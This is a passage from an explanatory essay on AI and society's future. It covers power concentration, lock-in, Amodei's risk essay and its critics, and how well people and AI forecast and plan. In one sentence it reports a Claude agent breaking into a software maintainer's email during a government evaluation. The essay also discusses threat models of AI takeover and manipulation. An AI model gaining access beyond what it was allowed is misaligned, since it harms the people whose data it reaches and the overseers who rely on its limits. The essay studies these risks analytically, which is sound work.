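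If AI did most work better and more cheaply, workers would earn much less, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a state income, while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, even as the economy booms.

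Making each AI obey its user doesn't prevent people from losing control. Suppose every company would prefer to keep people in charge of its investments, but AI makes better decisions in seconds. A company that insists on human approval loses business to competitors that don't. One company after another then hands control of its investments to AI, even though every AI does what its user asks.

Amodei argues that comparative advantage won't guarantee people work once AI is thousands of times more productive than they are. Some economists would say it always will, because even if AI is better at everything, both sides gain when people specialise in the tasks where they are least far behind. But if an hour of someone's work is worth $5 to a company and costs $6 to supervise, the company won't hire that person even for free.

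A harder objection is that people would notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that losses in one area weaken resistance in the others. As companies grow richer from AI, they can spend more on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Progress could stall if mass unemployment provoked a political backlash while workers still had votes and savings, or if AI companies lost revenue because their customers' customers ran out of money.

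So the outcome depends on whether people act while they still have leverage. Norway offers some hope. It grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived. But Norway still needs its citizens to work and to serve in its police and army, so it is only a partial precedent.

### Choices that become permanent

Lock-in means that some values, rulers or institutions become very hard to change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not by itself a permanent catastrophe, and that anyone predicting one has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. In the past, rulers have died, their supporters have changed sides, and later generations have lost interest in their ideas.

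MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how AI could weaken these corrections. A regime could store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its officials with fresh copies. Surveillance could identify dissidents before they organised. People might use future brain technology to make their own beliefs, or their children's, almost impossible to change. Countries could also build machines that enforced a treaty for ever, even if everyone who signed it came to regret it.

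Lock-in can happen without a tyrant. For example, a society might give every running copy of an AI one vote, out of concern for AI systems that might be conscious. The systems that copied themselves fastest would soon have a majority, and people could no longer vote to reverse the decision.

The main reason to doubt permanent lock-in is that a regime can fall in many ways, and AI would have to guard against all of them. Suppose a dictatorship has a 2% chance of falling each year, 1.5% from causes at home and 0.5% from foreign enemies. It has an even chance of lasting about 34 years. If AI removed every danger at home, this would rise to about 140 years, which would be terrible for the people living under it but far from permanent. To be permanent, a regime would also need to have no serious rivals, which is why a world government matters so much in MacAskill and Moorhouse's account. A world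 government could arise if one country came to dominate the rest, or if the major powers agreed to it as a way to manage rapid change, and its founding rules might last for an extremely long time.

### What can wait for later AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that it often makes sense to leave problems to later AI. For example, if AI will soon search for new drugs far faster than people can, paying more scientists to search by hand today achieves little beyond the next few years. They suggest considerations for deciding what to leave, which can be summarised as whether the problem will arrive before AI can help with it, whether the chance to act will disappear before then, and who will control the AI that is supposed to help.

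Writing rules for atomically precise manufacturing, which would build objects by guiding individual molecules into place, can mostly wait. The technology could produce excellent medicines as well as new weapons, so it will need careful rules. But it will probably arrive late in the acceleration, when AI is already very capable, and people today have little chance of writing useful rules for machines that nobody knows how to build. The main worry about waiting is that a dictator with superintelligence would write bad rules, but that is a reason to work now on preventing dictatorship rather than on the rules themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse would still like a few people to develop expertise in the subject.

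Deciding whom military AI should obey can't wait until superintelligence is available to help. AI well short of superintelligence could be enough to help a group seize a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before the danger of AI seizing power for itself, because an AI takeover is easier with the help of people who already have money and influence. The chance to act may also disappear early, since countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons and a politician elected today may still be in office when such AI arrives. A group that had taken over would also control any superintelligence developed later, and would not want to ask it how to restore democracy.

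People can also change the answers to these questions. Governments could agree not to send settlers or self-copying machines beyond the Solar System for now. That would leave more time to decide, with AI's help, who should own the rest of the galaxy. Governments could also revise procurement and privacy rules that would otherwise stop officials from using good AI advice when they need it.

### Sharing power before anyone has won

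Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the United States and China promising that whichever of them gets superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of having everything.

This follows if each additional share is worth less than the last. Suppose the value of controlling a share s of the world's resources is √s. For a country with a 20% chance of winning everything, the gamble is worth 0.2 × √1 + 0.8 × √0 = 0.2, while a guaranteed 20% is worth √0.2 ≈ 0.45. Its rival also gains, because an 80% chance of everything is worth 0.8 and a guaranteed 80% is worth √0.8 ≈ 0.89. Once the rival has won, however, keeping everything is worth 1 and honouring the deal is worth only 0.89, so it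 has no selfish reason to share.

More generally, a country whose chance of winning is p should accept any share above p², and its rival should be willing to give up any share below 1 − (1 − p)². The room for a deal shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer:

| Weaker side's chance of winning | Smallest share it should accept | Largest share its rival should offer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
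| 20% | 4% | 36% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both sides have more reason to agree if racing could also destroy the prize. If the chance of that is one in five and a deal would remove it, a rival with an 80% chance of winning the race should be willing to give up as much as 59%.

The calculation assumes that both sides judge their chances correctly. If each believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each will demand at least 64%, and no division can satisfy both. The assumption about value may also fail, because a leader who cares mainly about having no rivals might prefer to gamble. It makes sense otherwise, since the first fifth of the world's resources could buy a country security and a very comfortable life for its people, and the rest would add less. Enforcement is probably the biggest difficulty, because the winner of such a race could be strong enough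 to break any promise. A treaty would need more than goodwill behind it, such as AI systems that both sides had inspected and that would refuse to help either of them break it.

Forethought makes a similar argument about politics within a country. Today even powerful people have good reason to support strong protections against coups, since most of them would lose if someone else staged one. Their support may weaken once some of them see that they are likely to win.

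### Amodei's plan and its critics

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* covers most of these dangers and proposes a response to each. Amodei asks what a national security adviser should worry about if a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appeared in about 2027, with 50 million inhabitants, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

| Risk | Remedies that Amodei proposes |
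|---|---|
| AI acts on harmful goals of its own | Train models on a written statement of values; study their inner workings; publish faults; pass transparency laws |
| Individuals use AI for mass destruction | Filter dangerous answers; screen DNA orders; develop faster vaccines and cleaner indoor air |
| Governments or companies seize power | Deny advanced chips to China; arm democracies with AI but ban domestic mass surveillance and propaganda; watch AI companies closely |
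| AI causes mass unemployment and extreme inequality | Track job losses; encourage companies to do more with the same staff; expand philanthropy; tax the rich more heavily |
| Rapid progress has unexpected side effects | Use trustworthy AI to anticipate and prevent them |

Amodei acknowledges that these remedies can conflict. Surveillance that would catch a terrorist could also help a dictator, and democracies that arm themselves against autocracies might turn the same weapons on their own citizens. The proposed laws would deliberately start modest and become stricter if stronger evidence of danger appeared.

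Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, considers Amodei's remedies more valuable than his warnings. The business news site Quartz is more sceptical, describing the warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Amodei's commercial interest doesn't affect whether the risks are real, but it may influence his remedies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, finds it curious that Amodei's list of those most likely to misuse AI to seize power puts AI companies fourth, after China, the democracies and other undemocratic countries with large data centres.

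Mowshowitz thinks Amodei's essay misrepresents people who are more worried about AI than Amodei is. Amodei writes that their argument assumes an AI obsessed with a single narrow goal, whereas real models have a complicated mixture of humanlike motives. Yudkowsky has replied that the number of goals makes no difference, and that theorists imagine an AI with one goal only because it is easier to explain. This reply is partly convincing, since power is useful to an AI whether it has one goal or many. But Amodei also doubts whether models pursue their goals so single-mindedly, and Yudkowsky's point about the number of goals doesn't answer that.

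Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that the essay expects critics to prove definitively that the companies' project will destroy the world, when the companies should have to show that it won't. In January, Amodei thought it was feasible for Anthropic to train Claude during 2026 to almost never go against the spirit of its written values. It later emerged that a Claude agent had broken into a software maintainer's email during a British government evaluation. This was an exception to the behaviour Amodei hoped for, though one case doesn't show how rare such exceptions are.

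The most damaging criticism, made by both Mowshowitz and Ryan Greenblatt, is that the essay treats the country of geniuses as a stable condition that society can adapt to over several years, when those geniuses would immediately start building something more capable. This is hard to dismiss because Amodei himself writes in the essay that AI may be only one or two years from building its successor by itself. A new tax system or a constitutional amendment against AI surveillance, both of which he is open to, could easily take longer.

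## How far ahead people and machines can see

A government that wants a new tax system in place before AI displaces most workers has to start years ahead, so it needs some idea of what AI will be able to do and when. Companies and treaty negotiators have the same problem. Forecasts can fail because forecasters lack information, because they lack the right concepts, or because the system they are forecasting is chaotic. Greater intelligence helps with some of these problems much more than others.

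Missing information is the easiest limit on forecasting to fix, and AI is already good at finding it. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes an AI forecaster from the company Preseen that read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, thinks an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. But some information is secret, and some doesn't exist yet because it depends on decisions that nobody has made.

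Missing concepts are harder to deal with, because nobody can estimate the probability of something they have never thought of. A military planner in 1890 could have studied every army in Europe without wondering about nuclear weapons, since physicists had not yet discovered radioactivity. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that this limit is partly logical, because predicting a discovery in full detail would mean having already made it. A superintelligence might think of the missing ideas sooner, but people who made their plans before it existed would still be surprised.

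Chaos means that tiny differences grow until prediction fails, even if the forecaster knows all the relevant laws. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits what any mind can foresee. They define superintelligence as thinking power bound only by the laws of physics, so any limit they find also applies to real AI systems.

### Pinball and the prediction horizon

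Heninger (2023) works through a simplified pinball table. Three disks stand at the corners of a triangle. Each has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. The table is flat and frictionless, and the player wants the ball to bounce between the disks for as long as possible.

Imagine two possible paths for the ball, parallel and separated by a tiny distance d. They meet the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces in slightly different directions. The difference in angle is at least d/R. A ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrives, so the two paths then diverge by twice that, or 2d/R. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2L × d/R apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, which is 5 on this table. After N bounces,

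error ≥ (2L/R)^N × starting error

An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across. Twelve bounces multiply an error of that size by 5¹², or about 244 million, enlarging it to about 2.4 cm. That is more than a disk's radius, so two paths that started an atom's width apart could diverge enough for one to hit the middle of the next disk and the other to miss it. Better equipment can't remove this last uncertainty because, by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed and direction less certain, which ruins the prediction after a similar number of bounces. Professional players do well mainly by keeping the ball away from the chaotic parts of the table.

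Turning the formula round gives the prediction horizon, the number of bounces before the error reaches the largest size the player can tolerate:

N = ln(tolerable error ÷ starting error) ÷ ln(2L/R)

With a tolerable error of 2 cm, the horizon on Heninger's table is as follows:

| Starting error | Predictable bounces |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
| 0.001 mm | 6.2 |
| 0.00001 mm | 9.0 |
| The width of an atom | 11.9 |

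Each row is a hundred times more precise than the one above, but adds fewer than three bounces. The same holds for any system in which errors grow exponentially. If they grow at a rate λ, the horizon is

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerable error ÷ starting error)

The length of a useful forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, for example, measuring the atmosphere twice as accurately adds two days to the forecast, and adding ten days takes 32 times the accuracy. Heninger and Johnson put the limit of useful weather simulation at about ten days, after which historical averages for the location do better. They note that short-range forecasts have improved at a roughly steady pace, and guess that this is because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially harder.

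Chaotic systems can still be predictable on average. Nobody can forecast the weather in London on a particular day next year, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Such averages are reliable only while the underlying system stays the same. Heninger and Johnson point out that some chaotic systems drift, or can settle into several different patterns, and then even the averages can't be predicted. A society going through the transition to advanced AI is probably more like these less predictable systems.

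Single neurons can behave chaotically, but it is unclear whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic differences into different decisions. Heninger and Johnson think some important human behaviour is probably unpredictable even in principle, which would make it harder for an AI to control a particular person for long. This is limited reassurance, because chatbots moved people's beliefs by 12 points in persuasion experiments without needing to predict how any one person would respond. Nobody has measured how fast errors grow in politics or economics, so the formula can't give a date beyond which planning is useless.

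### How well people have predicted technology

Long-range forecasts have done best where a steady trend was already visible. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002 and concluded that fewer than half had arrived in time. In computing and communications, however, about 80% had, and Albright attributed this to costs in those fields already falling steadily in 1967. AI also has measurable trends in computing power and efficiency, so its technical progress may be easier to foresee than most, but its effects on society don't follow such steady trends.

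Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people. Some were experts in relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares 38 of the tournament's 172 questions with what happened. These are the probabilities that each group gave to the AI results that occurred:

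| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four misses are not independent, since one unexpected burst of progress in language models could have caused them all. The forecasters did not underestimate technology in general, as they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air by 2024. The median superforecaster expected 0.32 million tonnes a year and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

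Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasts from either group were no more accurate than assuming nothing would change or extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen, which makes these simple methods look more accurate than they otherwise would. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

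One-year forecasts of AI have been more accurate. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecast in its 2025 contest, which ranked more than 400 people, was about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later, so the contest gave little reason to trust either side's long-range view.

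A bigger surprise then came in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions, each with a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts that 277 experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave in August and September 2025. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one of the remaining problems by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

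OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, discovered with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof has 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs the next day. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected the result in 2035.

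Some of these forecasts look worse than they were. Several LEAP panellists gave low figures for 2027 and 2030 because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award, so they may have been predicting when the prize would be awarded rather than when the problem would be solved. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median date of December 2035 in mid-2026, but only 17 people had answered, and the AI had to work independently and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Timing matters less for another Metaculus question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), on which 230 forecasters put the chance at 38% in November 2025.

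This surprise alone would prove little, since events with a 10% probability happen one time in ten. Together with the errors from 2022, it suggests that experts tend to be too cautious when they forecast AI's technical progress more than a year ahead. They also disagree widely. A quarter of LEAP's experts thought there was at least an even chance of a Millennium result by 2030, while another quarter put it at 10% or less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that across all the panel's questions, about half the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Nearly all the experts expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies did.

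### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

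The Brier score rewards honesty. If the chance of rain is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect an average score of 0.21, while one who exaggerates and says 100% can expect a worse 0.30. But scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable, because some events are much easier to predict than others, and a forecaster who predicts only the easiest ones can get a nearly perfect score.

### ForecastBench and its critics

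The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which continually tests AI forecasters on events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so the AI cannot have seen the answers in training. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on events or estimate their chances.

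In October 2025 superforecasters still had a clear lead over the best AI model, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of research by Metaculus, notes that the trend at the time pointed to parity in about November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Parity arrived a few months before that central date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

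The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to evaluate their reasoning. A test of whether Cassi's accuracy differed from the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had values between 0.14 and 0.16. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they call a difference real. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, and the institute describes its results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. But Cassi was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

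In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. The human forecasts date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered once, mostly working alone. They normally discuss questions and update their answers, and research has found that teams do better than individuals. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for difficulty, and it accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

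Good Judgment also argues that the questions favour machines. Dataset questions reward looking up large amounts of data and working out how often something has happened before, and the institute agrees that AI may have an advantage there. The institute considers market questions a better test of judgement about one-off events. But its examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can answer both largely from statistics, and neither is much like the questions governments ask about new dangers.

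A more serious objection is that an AI could do well by copying. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's estimate for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those estimates. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with public code, tested whether 527 entries improved on the market estimates they were given. Resubmitting those estimates would score about 71 on the benchmark's 100-point index, where answering 50% to every question scores 50. The analysis found that 442 entries did significantly worse than the market estimates, and none did significantly better after a correction for the few that would look good by luck among so many.

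Cassi, with 76.6 points, and the superforecasters, with 75.6, came closest. Critics and the institute had singled out both before Dominus ran the test, so they can fairly be judged without the correction, and without it both beat the market price. The superforecasters had also seen the market estimates, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. Copying therefore explains much of typical entries' performance, but probably not all of Cassi's.

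Dominus also shows how much the market price helps. Basic models scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than answering 50% every time. These models also had no access to current news, so the lower score doesn't show what a well-equipped AI can do alone. Still, an AI that relies on market prices would be much less useful for questions that have no market.

The Financial Times tested this more directly by comparing an AI system with market forecasts of US interest rate decisions. By Good Judgment's account, the AI matched the market but couldn't identify where the market was wrong, and its explanations showed it relied heavily on market estimates. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. However, the company is describing its own product, and the evidence covers only interest rates.

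### Bots against professionals

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running new contests between AI bots and ten of its best human forecasters. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 99 questions from early 2026 that both groups answered, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The humans had three days for each question and could discuss it together. The bots couldn't see the humans' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions and combined their answers into a team forecast.

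For a yes-or-no event that happens, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ humans' probability). Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the humans did better. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.0, roughly what they would score by giving 49% to an event that happened when the humans gave it 60%. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25, and in summer −0.26, which is like giving 59.8% instead of 60%.

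The summer contest is the most recent comparison with new human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives a p-value of 0.935 for the difference between the two teams, so they were practically tied. When Metaculus ranked individual humans and bots together, humans still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Adding more bots didn't help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

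Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament of about fifty questions per season. Humans took the first two places in the spring 2026 cup, and Preseen's bot came third. De Neufville reports that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer cup, with five bots in the top ten. With so few questions, luck has a large effect on the rankings. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that only two of the spring's top ten humans were also in the top ten partway through the summer.

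The next year or two should show whether the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the remaining error comes from chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove. Their prediction would be supported if bots caught up with the best humans and then stopped improving. So far the results show only that bots have caught up, which would have to happen whether or not they go on to surpass the best humans.

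### From months to decades

All of these tests use precise questions that researchers can settle within months. They are good evidence that AI can estimate next quarter's car sales, but much weaker evidence that it can foresee how a society will change once machines do most of its work, because nobody has been able to check many forecasts of that kind. Researchers must wait ten years to check a ten-year forecast, and by then the AI that made it will be long out of date.

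Skill at short-range forecasts may not carry over to long-range ones. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the questions already settled and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The most accurate forecasters therefore had no common estimate of that risk for others to adopt.

In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch gave a 7% chance that Americans would catch half as many colds and similar infections by 2040. Preseen's AI forecaster gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement is reassuring only if they didn't all make the same mistake. FutureSearch's forecaster described the goal as extraordinarily ambitious "without transformative AI acceleration", which sets aside the development most likely to make the forecast wrong.

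The other example was a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. The blog's author, who supports such a treaty, suspected that the question was too unusual for the systems to answer well, but admitted that this was a convenient reason to ignore their forecasts. Both the suspicion and the admission are reasonable. The low forecasts are a reason not to rely on a treaty alone, but a treaty depends on what people decide, and a forecast of failure could make failure more likely by persuading them not to try.

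Foresight may also get worse when people need it most. If forecasts fail after a certain amount of change rather than a certain amount of time, a tenfold acceleration would shrink a one-year horizon to about five weeks. AI partly makes up for this by making forecasts faster and cheaper. The forecast about colds took five minutes and cost $8, whereas a team of human superforecasters might need weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. A government could therefore repeat its forecasts every day and quickly notice when they changed.

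Frequent forecasts are useful only if someone can still change the plan. Suppose a five-year plan depends on one important prediction a year, each with an 80% chance of being right. All five will be right only about a third of the time. If people can revise the plan each year, they don't need all five predictions in advance, provided they can still correct one year's mistake in the next. Revisions therefore have to come before steps that nobody can undo. The same reasoning applies to launch policies that respond to safety test results.

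Some measures take longer to prepare than anyone can reliably see ahead. If a treaty takes two years to negotiate and useful warning comes six months before the danger, a government that waits for the warning will be eighteen months late. To finish in time, it would have to start negotiating while the danger is still uncertain, but it could write the treaty so that its strictest terms apply only if AI reaches an agreed level of ability.

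## What a better planner could do, and whether people could check its plans

If even a superintelligence can't foresee how a chaotic world will develop, its plans may not be much better than those of a capable human government. It could be far ahead of people in mathematics and still have only a slight advantage in running a company or fighting a war. In that case its strategic advice would be less useful than enthusiasts hope, but people would also find it easier to resist an AI with aims of its own.

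### The case for a small gap

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in engineering, hacking and much of science, but they expect its advantage in long-term strategy to be small. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the product on its own merits, as with a bridge design or software. A goal is long-term if nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out, as with a plan to raise a country's income over a generation.

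They mainly argue that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns as plans reach further ahead. A sophisticated model can predict much better than a simple one at short range, but its errors grow at longer range until it does no better than a rule of thumb that anyone could use.

Barak and Edelman support this with the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and economists about 1.0. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees earned three times as much as the doctors but scored only 0.85 above average, while parliamentarians scored 0.7 above and mayors 0.6. If quick information processing were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

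The Swedish figures are weak evidence about superintelligence because they show who gets these jobs, and voters and company boards also look for charm and good connections. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from the research group AI Impacts, makes a similar point and adds that working out which rules of thumb to use is itself difficult. Differences of half a standard deviation between people also reveal little about a system far outside the human range. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that scientists make long-term plans too. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, well before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

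Barak and Edelman also argue that an AI that makes long-term plans should be compared with people who have powerful AI tools. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing with a company run entirely by AI. If extra intelligence does little to improve strategy, the two should do about equally well.

Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to the limit in political forecasting and in persuading others to act against their own interests. They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI.

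*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, uses two examples to show how easily people mistake a human limit for a natural one. Predictions of how proteins fold levelled off at about 40% accuracy until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. In chess, the former world champion Garry Kasparov argued for almost two decades that a person working with a computer could beat the best computer alone, but by about 2013 the person contributed nothing. The chess example shows that a partnership between people and AI can stop being stronger than the AI alone. It doesn't settle what would happen to the human chief executive, because companies don't compete under fixed rules as chess players do.

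On persuasion, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held up better than it may seem. AI has beaten professional canvassers at changing political attitudes, but people lose nothing by changing an opinion. In one of the tests Narayanan and Kapoor criticise, the most participants could lose was a £20 bonus, which went to charity. AI has also persuaded people to sign petitions, but they give up little by signing.

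Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* tries to estimate how far forecasting could still improve. It starts from a 2010 study in which betting markets beat simple statistical models of sports results and film takings by only 3% to 6%. But sports leagues use salary caps and similar rules to keep matches even, which makes results harder to predict. On world events, good forecasters have already beaten guesswork by about three times as much as the markets did in sport.

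The author then imagines a market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen. He or she assumes that the step from the best people to the best possible AI is as large as an earlier improvement, such as the one from simple models to betting markets or from human to computer chess. The AI's average forecast would then be between 54% and 62%. The author calls this napkin maths, and puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters at about 70%.

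A small advantage on each decision can add up to a large one overall. Suppose one planner gets 54% of close decisions right and its rival gets 50%. Over 101 independent decisions, the better planner has a 79% chance of getting most of them right, and over 1,001 decisions the chance is more than 99%. Real decisions are less independent, and one terrible mistake can outweigh a hundred good choices. Even so, the example supports AI Impacts' verdict on Barak and Edelman, that the gap may be smaller than people expect but probably isn't close to zero.

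### Steering instead of predicting

Planners don't have to predict everything that could affect their plans. In a discussion of Heninger and Johnson's work on chaos, one commenter points out that people cope with the weather partly by forecasting it, but also by finding ways to handle whatever comes.

For example, suppose wind and bumps push a car another centimetre off course every second, and any existing error doubles every second because a car pointing slightly the wrong way keeps drifting. (These numbers are invented.) If nobody steers, the car is about ten metres off course after ten seconds. Now suppose a driver looks at the road from time to time and removes 90% of the error each time.

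| Time between corrections | Error just before each correction, once it settles |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.25 cm |
| 2 seconds | 5 cm |
| 3 seconds | 35 cm |
| 4 seconds | Grows without limit |

The error multiplies by 2^T in the T seconds between corrections, and each correction leaves a tenth of it. The driver therefore stays on the road only if

0.1 × 2^T < 1, so T < 3.3 seconds

The driver never needs to know where the next gust will come from. Correcting either more often or more precisely helps. A driver who removed 99% of the error could wait twice as long between glances.

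This greatly weakens the argument from chaos, though the argument still rules out some popular stories about AI. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice, which sets off a chain of events ending in factories that can kill everyone. No mind could plan such a chain, because the errors would grow at every link with nobody there to correct them. An AI that could keep sending messages, hiring people and checking the results wouldn't need to plan the whole chain in advance.

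A good planner can also avoid situations that depend on prediction. Another commenter expects that a well-behaved superintelligence, asked to solve a problem, would look for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable events. One way to do this is to keep options open. Suppose the next pandemic is equally likely to be influenza or a coronavirus. A specialised vaccine factory would save 100,000 lives if it is influenza and none if it isn't, while an adaptable factory would save 80,000 either way. The adaptable factory would save 30,000 more lives on average, and the government wouldn't have to guess which disease is coming.

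AI could also notice a problem and respond in seconds, where a committee might take a month. It could assign a copy of itself to every factory, ship and hospital in a plan, and the copies could pool what they learned without the rivalries that divide government departments, though they would probably share the same blind spots. One commenter imagines an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually able people working together, each thinking at 100 times human speed. No existing government could match it, although chaos would still limit its forecasts.

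Steering is also limited by how often new information arrives. A driver who can see the road only once every four seconds won't stay on it by thinking a thousand times faster. An AI managing an economy would face the same problem if it had to wait three months for each set of official statistics, although it might collect better data itself. Opponents who watch closely and react quickly can also cancel out much of what a more intelligent rival does, unless the rival disables them first. Influence over a person may need constant upkeep too. A commenter suggests that a retreat in the countryside could be enough to free someone from a mildly superhuman manipulator's influence.

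The result of Barak and Edelman's contest may therefore depend more on which company corrects its mistakes sooner than on which one sees further ahead. A human chief executive who insists on understanding every decision would slow those corrections, even with excellent AI advisers.

### Expecting a win without predicting the moves

A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's next move but can be almost certain of losing. If the beginner could always predict the grandmaster's moves, the beginner could play them and be just as good. Yudkowsky calls this combination of uncertainty about the moves and confidence about the result Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who doubted that authors could realistically portray minds far more intelligent than their own.

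Chess ratings put numbers on this kind of confidence. Under the standard formula, a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's can expect to score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

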